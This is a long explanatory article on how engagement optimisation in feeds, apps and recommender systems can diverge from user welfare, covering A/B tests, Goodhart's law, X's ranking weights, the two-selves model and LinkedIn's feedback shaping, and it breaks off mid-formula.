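# Engagement optimisation in AI-driven products and its effects on users

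## How products are tuned to measured behaviour

Engagement optimisation is the practice of choosing what a digital product shows or asks to raise predicted or measured engagement. Engagement means any recorded action or time spent by a user, such as a click, a like, a comment, a minute of video or a finished lesson. Social media feeds are the best-known case, but the same methods are used in language courses, fitness apps, games, workplace software and chatbots. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists maximising predicted engagement among the most common ways to design feed software. Meta's apps alone, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, averaged 3.64 billion daily users, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

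How much people use a product is different from how much it benefits them. User welfare means how well off a person is, judged by what she prefers on reflection, her life satisfaction, her health or her money, regardless of how many hours she uses the product. Most of the argument about engagement optimisation concerns how far use and welfare diverge.

### Basic terms

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user based on predictions about that user. One such system chooses the rows of films on a streaming service's home page. A platform may run many recommender systems, including separate ones for the main feed, comments, notifications and autoplayed videos.

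Gamification is the use of points, levels, badges, streaks or rankings outside games. For example, a running app might award a badge for a user's tenth run.

Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period, and churn is the share who do not. If a hundred people install a recipe app and thirty open it again the following week, weekly retention is 30% and churn is 70%. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes retention, which reflects a person's choice to use the platform at all, from engagement, which is what they do with the items on it. Someone who clicks on forty posts in one visit and never returns adds to engagement but not to retention.

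A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Exam marks are a school's proxy for education.

An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a simple test on Microsoft's property site, which earned a fee whenever a visitor clicked through a "Find a home" box to a partner. The team split visitors among six designs of the box, and the winning design raised revenue by almost 10%.

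### The tuning loop

Put together, these parts make a cycle. In a video app it might run as follows.

1. The app logs behaviour: what each user watched, skipped, replayed or shared, and at what hour.
2. Engineers train a model on the log to predict behaviour. Given this user and this clip, how likely is she to watch to the end?
3. The software combines such predictions into a score for each clip and shows the clips that score highest. It can choose a prompt the same way, for instance which reminder to send and when.
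4. Staff build a variant, say a new model or a differently worded reminder, and give it to a random group while another group keeps the old version.
5. They compare the two groups on a target metric and keep the variant that raised it. The behaviour that follows goes into the log, and the cycle starts again.

Tests that decide whether to launch a feature typically last one to two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The gains from individual changes are often tiny, but they accumulate. Meta said on its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that its largest single-release ranking improvement to Reels, Instagram's short videos, increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Time spent on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage over the year, and Meta credited most of that to better recommendations.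 The company also uses AI agents to help test ranking changes, which reduces the human labour needed. Management at Duolingo, the language-learning company, said on the *DUOL Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that it planned thousands of A/B tests for 2026.

Tuning a product this way can harm users without anyone intending it. Designers are poor at guessing what will work. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. Teams therefore choose between variants by testing them, and the test shows which variant won but not why. For example, a team might test ten reminder messages, one of which happens to make people feel guilty. If guilt brings more of them back, that message wins, even though its writer may have thought it was merely friendly.

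A real case from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is stranger, because the winning change was a mistake. A bug in an experiment gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. With bad results on the page, people had to search again, and the advertisements looked relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues explain the puzzle by splitting the number of queries into factors:

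queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The total number of queries a search engine receives is the number of users multiplied by sessions per user and queries per session. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so the team can't use that number to judge a change. Sessions per user should go up, since satisfied people come back. Queries per session should usually go down, provided that people still find what they came for. A team that tries to increase total queries can therefore succeed by making the search engine worse. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its target instead.

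Microsoft's engineers could trace the rise in queries to a bug. A change that made search results slightly worse and raised queries by half a per cent would have looked like an ordinary success. Their remedy is still a measure of behaviour, and it works only as long as people return because they are satisfied.

Short tests can also favour changes that reduce engagement in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. The removed terms were mainly ones that demoted clickbait and ad-heavy pages. After a month these users were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, so a two-week test would have favoured the change. After two years they were less active than everyone else.

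### Why firms measure behaviour and not welfare

Behaviour is easy to measure because the product records it as it runs, and the figures arrive within hours. Measuring welfare takes surveys or months of follow-up. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) observes that engagement is often only a crude proxy for what users get out of a product, and that firms rarely collect data on that benefit. Even a firm that tried would have difficulty detecting changes in welfare. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking seldom shift satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. The effects may be small, or the experiments may be too short and insensitive to detect them, and a null result from a two-week test doesn't show which explanation is correct.

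Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said two things drive revenue: engaging experiences and the company's effectiveness at making money from that engagement. In the same remarks, Meta treated reshares and time spent as strong signs that people were getting content that suited them better. Using behaviour as a proxy in this way may often be right, but the Bing users who searched more were not getting better results.

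Subscription businesses track similar numbers. Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* (2026) states a mission to develop the best education in the world, and its table of highlights starts with 52.7 million daily users and 12.2 million paying subscribers. On the Duolingo call, management included better language teaching in its plans for 2026, which it described as "in service of growing DAUs faster" (daily active users). Daily practice probably helps people learn a language, but a count of daily users doesn't measure whether they are learning.

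A third source of income is training data, the text and other material from which AI models learn. Suppose a woman explains on Reddit, the discussion site, how to fix a leaking boiler. Her comment keeps her, and later its readers, on pages that carry advertisements. It also adds to a record of which questions she will answer, which can inform what the site shows her next. Reddit can also license the text to AI firms. Reddit (2025) reported $549 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2025 and $36 million in other revenue, which came mainly from licensing content to AI firms such as Google and OpenAI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here’s What I Got Epically Wrong About Reddit* (2025). Licensing therefore made up at most about 6% of that quarter's revenue. In a later quarter, advertising still supplied $762 million of $805 million in revenue, according to eMarketer's *Reddit posts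 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*.

Moehring and colleagues point out that people who spend more time on a platform see more advertisements and provide more data for targeting later ones, which makes further engagement more valuable. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which convened the group behind *Better Feeds*, found that many companies pass this incentive on to employees by tying their performance measures and rewards to engagement metrics. A designer who suspects that a feature wastes people's time may have no metric to support that concern.

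### Goodhart's law

This difficulty is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's original observation, made in 1975, was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, quotes the remark in full.

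*Embedded Agency* uses Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to serve the underlying goal, and each has a likely counterpart in consumer products. In the regressional form, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the top scores are partly due to error. For example, some of the most-watched videos played to people who had fallen asleep. In the extremal form, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. People who use a language app for half an hour a day may learn more, but the same may not be true at six hours. In the causal form, someone raises the proxy without changing what normally produces it. Frequent notifications can make users open an app as often as contented users do, but will not make them content. In the adversarial form, other people game the measure, as when a video maker begs for likes because likes bring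 promotion.

The harm from optimising a measure depends on how the discrepancies between the measure and the goal are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy. Optimising means keeping only cases in which *M* is very high. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law appears. If very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of the goal (that is, if *ξ* has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than that of *G*), the correlation between *M* and *G* turns negative among the top values of *M*, so higher scores tend to go with worse outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also allows for a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the measure stays informative and the goal rises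 to its maximum.

So the law describes a tendency. Some products can keep benefiting their users however hard they push engagement. In this model, the outcome depends on the behaviour of rare, extreme errors, which a firm cannot detect if it never measures *G*.

### The motives involved

The products discussed here raise engagement mainly by appealing to a few ordinary motives. People want to achieve, to get better at something and to see that they have. They compare themselves with others to judge how they are doing. They also want social validation, which products supply through signs of approval from other people or from a machine that imitates them. Finally, people show loss aversion, meaning that a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size, which helps explain why a long streak can feel too valuable to break.

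People are intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a reward. A guitarist may practise because she likes the sound or because an app gives her points. Often she does it for both reasons, and which one matters more can change without her noticing.

These motives are not defects, and a good teacher appeals to several of them. Xi, Rousi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about game features in *Benefits and detriments with respect to the ethics and sustainability of gamification*. Social features can both support and pressure users, and goals that make a system usable when they are clear can take away users' freedom to choose when they are rigid. They add that some providers deliberately exploit psychological vulnerabilities to maximise retention, spending or data collection. The paper is an editorial introducing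 other people's studies, so it can't be used to estimate how common this is.

### Persuasion, habit, compulsion and exploitation

People tend to use "persuasion", "habit" and "compulsion" interchangeably when they complain about their phones. Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone does through an appeal she can recognise and turn down, such as a weekly email that suggests a new recipe. A habit is behaviour that a cue sets off with little thought. Brushing one's teeth is a habit most people are glad to have. Behaviour becomes a compulsion when someone keeps doing it although she wants to stop and has tried.

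As a working test, a product exploits a user when it gains from behaviour that the user would reject on reflection. Exploitation does not require intent, because the tuning loop can produce such behaviour by itself.

The appeal to reflection has a basis in theory. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A kind host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The paper models a person as having an impulsive self and a forward-looking one, and treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's own. A platform that cares only about its users' happiness can still make the host's mistake if it infers their wishes from their behaviour. By the test above, the host has served the guest badly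 without exploiting him, because the host gains nothing from the refill, unlike a bar that charges by the bowl.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a case closer to actual products. A user puts on calm music while she works, and the service keeps playing tracks because it earns more the longer she listens. If she wanted three hours of calm music, both sides gain and there is nothing to object to. But suppose the service drifts towards catchier songs because they keep people listening, and she gets less work done. If she would reject that trade on reflection, the test is met, even if the songs were pleasant.

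The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe reflection directly. Researchers can ask people for their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want rather than what their behaviour suggests, but people also say what sounds respectable. Researchers can also look for regret or attempts to cut down, but neither is conclusive. Users differ as well. One learner may be grateful for a reminder that another would switch off for good if she stopped to think, so a claim that a product exploits "its users" needs an estimate of how many users it applies to.

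## Ranking by predicted behaviour and where it departs from what users want

Most large platforms rank posts in their feeds mainly by predicting how each user will respond to them. Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit all adopted this method after using chronological order or some other rule, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### The feed score

For one user and one post, a model estimates the probability of each action she might take, such as liking the post, commenting on it or sharing it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

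score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is that action's weight. The probabilities come from a model trained on past behaviour, while the weights are a business decision. Suppose a platform gives likes a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 15, and has two posts to rank.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
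| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.49 |

Post B ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it as she is to like post A. B's predicted probability of a comment is 0.02 higher and A's predicted probability of a like is 0.06 higher, so B ranks first whenever a comment has more than three times the weight of a like. If the company cut the comment weight from 15 to 2, this user would see post A first, even though the predictions about her had not changed.

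The sum also treats all comments alike, unless the platform predicts different kinds separately. If post B insults the user's home town, a 3% chance that she writes a furious reply counts as much as a 3% chance that she asks the author for a recipe.

Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want the weights that maximise long-term retention but have no agreed way to find them. Experiments have to be large and long, so a team can try only a few of the possible combinations. Past logs are plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways the logs don't record. Participants in their workshop did share the rule of thumb that actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, are worth more for retention than actions that take little effort. Consistent with this, YouTube reported fewer clicks in the short run and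 higher retention in the long run after it switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time.

### The weights at X

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists the 2023 ranking weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, values a reply at 27 retweets, about twice what those weights imply. A revision may explain the gap, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that the file had already changed once since its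 release.

On 13 August 2026, X released the working weights of its "For You" feed. Antipov (2026) lists the main ones in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
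| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

If a comment counts as a reply, these weights would give posts A and B from the invented example scores of 0.10 and 0.17, so B would still rank first.

The weights multiply the probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight it would have almost no influence on the score. For a viewer with a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.05 to the score and the report term subtracts about 0.023. Some readers divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next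 day to correct them.

X then adjusts the total. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions and five adjustments after them. A second post by the same account keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. When two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20. This favours friends' posts that the viewer will probably answer, but does little for those she would read without replying.

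By early December 2026 the weights had changed again, to 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The penalty was larger than in August in absolute terms but smaller relative to a like, and the order of posts depends on the relative weights. A predicted "not interested" now cancels about 79 predicted likes, down from 86 in August. X also labels posts that push people to reply, and says it gives them no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule was already in force. If it is, X has responded to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law by ignoring predicted replies where authors are most likely to be gaming them.

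Researchers told Engadget that an earlier release in 2026 was of little use to anyone trying to understand the platform. The August release supplied the weights, but outsiders still lack the probabilities, which depend on the behaviour of real users, because the data X published for experiments are synthetic.

### Feeds in order of time

Several platforms have kept a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years and compared them with everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues report that the users on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and came back less often, and that the difference lasted.

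Publicly available figures show the same pattern. In one Facebook experiment, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In 2020, three months of a semi-chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter moved a group of users to a chronological feed in 2016 and kept them on it, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. For comparison, the Reels improvement that Meta singled out in 2026 raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

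These comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the users with ranked feeds had the whole production formula, including its quality scores and diversity rules. The experiments also changed only what individual viewers saw. People kept writing posts for an audience that mostly had ranked feeds, so the results don't show what a wholly chronological Facebook would be like.

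Chronological feeds can also show users more untrustworthy or abusive material than ranked feeds do. In the 2020 experiments, switching users to a chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group saw "marginally abusive" tweets at a rate about 8% higher. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds in these cases also used quality scores, which may have kept such material down.

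### A campaign against late-night use

A recommender that ranks by predicted behaviour also keeps learning from users' behaviour, including their responses to well-meant campaigns. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse an experiment that one of China's largest short-video apps ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most of them under thirty seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the app added a small bonus to these clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., stopping once the user had received one reminder.

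The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 users, half of them from the treatment group, late-night use during the campaign week was 14.75% higher with the bonus than without it, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the controls, so the effect on recipients must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that a reminder nearly doubled their late-night use. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use in the treatment group was still 3.6% higher.

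Their explanation is that the campaign retrained the recommender. Before it, the system had rarely shown some users anything involving celebrities, so those users had few chances to show they liked it. The bonus led the system to show them one such clip, and their reactions became training data. The system then revised its estimate of their tastes and changed their feeds to match. The share of gaming videos rose by almost 4% and stayed higher for the next eight weeks, while the share of videos about books fell by more than 2%. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity entertainment generally gained the most.

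Random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute, but the explanation for it is less certain. A clip by a famous actor may simply have advertised entertainment videos, a possibility Luo and colleagues discuss. Some results also fit their account poorly. Celebrity entertainment gained less than gaming did, and music videos declined even though eleven of the twenty-eight celebrities were singers.

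Luo and colleagues describe the revised feeds as better matched to what users wanted, but a viewer who meant to sleep at two and was still watching gaming clips at three might disagree. Usage data alone can't show who is right, as Kleinberg and colleagues explain with their model of the impulsive and the forward-looking self.

### The two-selves model

In the model, a user works through a sequence of posts. If a post appeals to her impulsive self, she goes on to the next without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, her forward-looking self decides whether to continue. The forward-looking self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the impulsive self is likely to behave.

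Four numbers determine how a session goes:

- *p*, the "moreishness" of the content, is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self.
- *q*, its span, is the probability after each post that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of a post to the forward-looking self while she still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one post takes.

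A session has two phases. In the first, the user is getting something out of the app. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and each post is worth *v* − *W* more to her than the alternative. In the second phase she has had enough, but her impulsive self keeps going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, each of which costs her *W*. Adding the two phases gives the expected session length *T* and the expected utility *S*:

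*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, she stays away and both are zero. The platform can observe *T* but not *S*.

Take an invented case in which *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Session length *T* | Utility *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
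| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.923 | 13 + 1 = 14 | 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 (a visit would be worth −4) |

In an A/B test against the first row, either the second or the third would lengthen sessions from 11 posts to 14, and the team would probably launch either change. But the moreish version cuts the user's benefit by three quarters, while the more interesting version raises it by more than a third.

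The last row explains why sessions lengthen as *p* rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, and why the user quits altogether beyond that point. At the peak, sessions average 15 posts and utility is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the quitting to going cold turkey. They prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility.

Moreish content is sometimes better, though, as when a thriller is hard to put down because it is good. Suppose that in the same example *v* rises with *p*, from 1.5 when *p* is 0 to 1.7 when *p* is 0.5, and keeps rising at the same rate. The user's utility then climbs from 5 to 6 over that range before it starts to fall. Session length doesn't reveal this decline, because it keeps rising until utility reaches zero, at a *p* of about 0.9.

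Even without impulse, the most engaging content may not be the most useful to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than some alternative, it must either be more moreish or hold her for longer while giving her less value per post. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With *p* = 0, two videos worth 4 each leave the user with a utility of 6, while ten worth 1.5 each leave her with 5. The Bing users who searched more because of bad results, not impulse, were in the same position.

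Maximising engagement is therefore safe if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. The paper puts a limit on the damage in that case:

loss of utility ≤ 2*βT* + *α*(*v*₀ + *β*)/(1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the highest moreishness of any content, *β* is the largest difference between the value of any content and a typical value *v*₀, and *T* is the session length under the feed that would be best for the user. With *α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.01, *v*₀ = 1.5 and *T* = 10, the best feed is worth about 5 to the user, and she loses at most 0.28 under engagement ranking. Values must be nearly equal for this limit to be so low. With *β* = 0.2, the maximum loss would be about 4.1.

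To look for signs of which case they are in, platforms can survey people after their sessions. In the model, if *p* is larger than *q*, then beyond a certain length longer sessions go with lower utility, and if *q* is larger they go with higher utility. Platforms can also ask people how long they would have liked to stay. The user in the second row of the table, for example, wanted 10 posts and looked at 14.

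The model also helps to interpret the chronological-feed experiments. Because the forward-looking self decides whether to visit, return visits show something that session length doesn't, which is that *S* is above zero. They don't show how large *S* is, since a person comes back whether it is 5.5 or 1. Higher retention therefore suggests that ranking makes the app worth opening for some people who would otherwise stay away, but it can't show that regular users get more out of each visit.

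The model assumes that past use creates no craving, that posts early and late in a session are alike, and that users correctly predict their own weakness. Its most questionable assumption is that the impulsive self's enjoyment has no value. An hour of silly videos may be worth something even to a person who had planned to read. How much that enjoyment should count is an ethical question that can't be answered from session data.

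### The cost of steering a feed

A user who dislikes what her feed has become can try to retrain it by ignoring what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* analyses the burden this places on her. In its music example, all listeners spend longer on catchy songs, but calm music is better for those who are working. The service doesn't know whether the user is working or relaxing, and it updates its guess from what she agrees to play. She thinks ahead when deciding whether to press play, but impulse determines how long she then listens.

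For the service to favour calm music, she has to turn down catchy songs often enough that they bring in less listening time on average than calm ones. If a catchy selection keeps her for ten minutes and a calm one for four, she must play fewer than 40% of the catchy selections the service offers. Each time she turns one down, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. The paper shows that steering benefits only users who look far enough ahead, beyond what it calls a critical horizon. Less patient users end up adapting to the algorithm. Steering is also harder when many other listeners do want catchy songs, because their tastes shape the service's first guess about everyone.

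Steering is much easier if the listener can press a button that gives her nothing but tells the service she isn't interested, because she no longer needs to look so far ahead. X's "not interested" option works roughly this way, but Cunningham and colleagues found that few people tend to use such controls. The mathematical result also depends on listeners knowing how the service will respond to them. Most people can only guess, so steering a real feed is probably harder.

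### An audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers also retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

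The table shows the difference ranking made, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers varied in the chronological feeds.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the political side the reader didn't belong to (+0.24), and its tweets left readers with a lower opinion of that side (−0.17). Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also slightly more happiness.

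Overall, people said they slightly preferred the ranked tweets, though the ranked feed did worse for political tweets. The difference in use was much larger, with Twitter's long-term chronological group seeing 38% fewer tweets. The two-selves model predicts that such gaps between use and stated preference can occur, but they don't prove the model right, since participants may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy arguments.

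Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook's rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham and colleagues quote this remark and also cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, in which users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it was among those with the widest reach.

Milli and colleagues then gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and rebuilt her feed from the ten highest scorers. The new feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked ones. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on her opponents stayed at about the same level. A variant that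 broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it and avoided the tilt towards the participant's own side. These results give at best a rough idea of what a platform could do with its full supply of tweets, because there were only about twenty per person to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and they rated every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. It is also unclear whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues mention an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that measured the effect of ranking over up to three months and found no significant change in how people felt about the two political sides.

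The audit also describes a ranker that X has since replaced. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the version published in January 2026 relies on a model that processes a user's history of likes, replies and shares, with no hand-made features. The complaint has continued since the replacement, and Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports a newer study of X with a similar finding about posts that provoke anger.

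### How much use is unwanted

Rating tweets shows which content people want but not how much time they want to spend on it. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied time use in a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid some participants to use social media less for a limited period, and gave some a tool to limit their own future screen time.

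The optional limits substantially reduced social media use, which suggests that people had been using it more than they wanted. Use also stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it is partly habit. The three economists fitted an economic model to these results and attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. At that rate, a person who spends an hour and a half a day on social media would spend about an hour if she could keep to her own plans.

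The estimate depends on treating a person's plans as her real preference, much as Kleinberg and colleagues do. It is also an average, and it does not attribute the other 69% of use to weakness of will. The experiment varied payments and limits, not feeds, so it does not measure how much ranking contributes. Some of the 31% would presumably remain in a chronological feed, since people can also spend longer than they planned reading posts in chronological order.

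### When behaviour is a good guide

Defenders of engagement ranking start from revealed preference, the economic principle that people's choices show what they want. Someone may say in a survey that she wants documentaries, then happily watch cookery programmes every night. Surveys also reach only a small fraction of users. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its model's predictions of survey answers about individual posts typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. A company that ranked purely by such predictions would be relying on a weak signal.

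There is also evidence that personalisation benefits consumers. Luo and colleagues review studies in which it made people more likely to click and buy, and they credit it with making searching easier and matching people better with what they find. Most such studies measure the gain in clicks, purchases or time, so they partly assume, rather than show, that increases in these leave consumers better off. The Twitter audit is more useful because it surveyed people directly, and it found a real but very small benefit over a chronological feed.

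The defence of ranking by predicted behaviour is strongest where people choose deliberately and can quickly tell whether they chose well. Someone who looks up how to fix a dripping tap and then stops searching has probably found an answer. Buying, subscribing and bookmarking also take some thought, which may be why these actions are more strongly linked to retention. In the two-selves model, such settings have little moreishness, but the defence also holds only if the value of what people find varies little.

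Several workshop participants reported that the tendency of engaging posts to be of poor quality was stronger for politics and health. Half of the posts about the 2016 American election that drew the most engagement on Facebook were misinformation. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop also used modified ranking for civic and health content.

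Behaviour over months is also a better guide to what users want than behaviour over weeks, as Facebook's experiment with its quality terms suggested. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar case at YouTube, which demoted videos it judged trashy or too much like a tabloid. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, a large enough drop for the change to fail an ordinary launch test. By three months, they were watching more than a comparison group that had kept the old ranking.

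## Likes, follower counts and notifications as rewards

The ranking that determines what readers see also determines how many readers an author gets. Suppose a woman posts a photograph of a cake. The app shows it to some of her followers and perhaps a few strangers. Some like it, one or two comment, and she gets the notifications over the next hours or days. She can't predict how much approval she will get, or when. If the cake does much better than her usual pictures of the garden, she will probably post another cake, and sooner than usual.

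When someone posts a picture of a cake she baked, the number of likes depends both on what viewers think of it and on how many people the platform shows it to. If 5% of viewers like it, showing it to 400 people brings 20 likes and showing it to 100 brings 5. If she sees only the likes, she may mistake a change in distribution for a change in what people think of her baking. Follower counts are a slower reward. A new follower is a sign of approval that stays on her profile and is likely to enlarge the audience for her later posts.

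### How LinkedIn redistributed feedback

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has used this control deliberately. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe a model that predicts whether a member will post in the coming week. One of its inputs is the feedback she received over the past month, meaning likes, comments and reshares. The engineers then calculate how much the predicted probability would rise if she received one more piece of feedback, and call the difference her feedback sensitivity. The feed ranks posts by

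score = *a* × (value to the reader) + (1 − *a*) × (chance that the reader reacts) × (author's sensitivity)

where *a* sets how much the reader's interests count against the author's. Sensitivity falls as an author's expected feedback rises, so a colleague who posts for the first time in months can rank above a popular author whose post the reader would have liked slightly more. The most sensitive members were those who still visited the site but had contributed nothing for four weeks.

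Tu and colleagues changed the feeds of each author's connections and measured what the author did. An ordinary A/B test would not have worked, because an author's likes come from other people's feeds. LinkedIn had earlier introduced a cruder version of the rule, which raised the number of authors who kept posting from one week to the next by 5.3%. The new model raised the number of people who got a prompt response to a public contribution by a further 4.9%. It also raised the number who kept posting by a further 3.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

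LinkedIn wanted members to post more, though many were probably glad of the replies. The paper uses members' likelihood of posting as a proxy for how much they get out of posting on the site, assuming that people who find it valuable keep contributing. This measure also counts it as a success when someone posts again because the silence after their last post bothered them.

*Producer Engagement*, a study of an experiment on another social platform, found that users who received more engagement posted more and engaged more with other people's posts. It suggests that platforms could increase overall use by finding the users who respond most strongly to engagement and directing more of it to them.

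### The reward-learning account of posting

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, propose that people learn from likes much as a rat learns from food it can get by pressing a lever at any time. Pressing takes effort, so the rat should not press constantly. But the more food it has been getting, the more it loses by waiting. The theory predicts that people will wait less time between posts when they have been getting many likes.

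The model keeps a running estimate of each user's average reward, *R̄*, and a number *P* that sets how long she tends to wait between posts. After each post it calculates a prediction error, *δ*, which is positive if the post went better than she had reason to expect:

*δ* = *R* − *C*/*τ* − *R̄τ*

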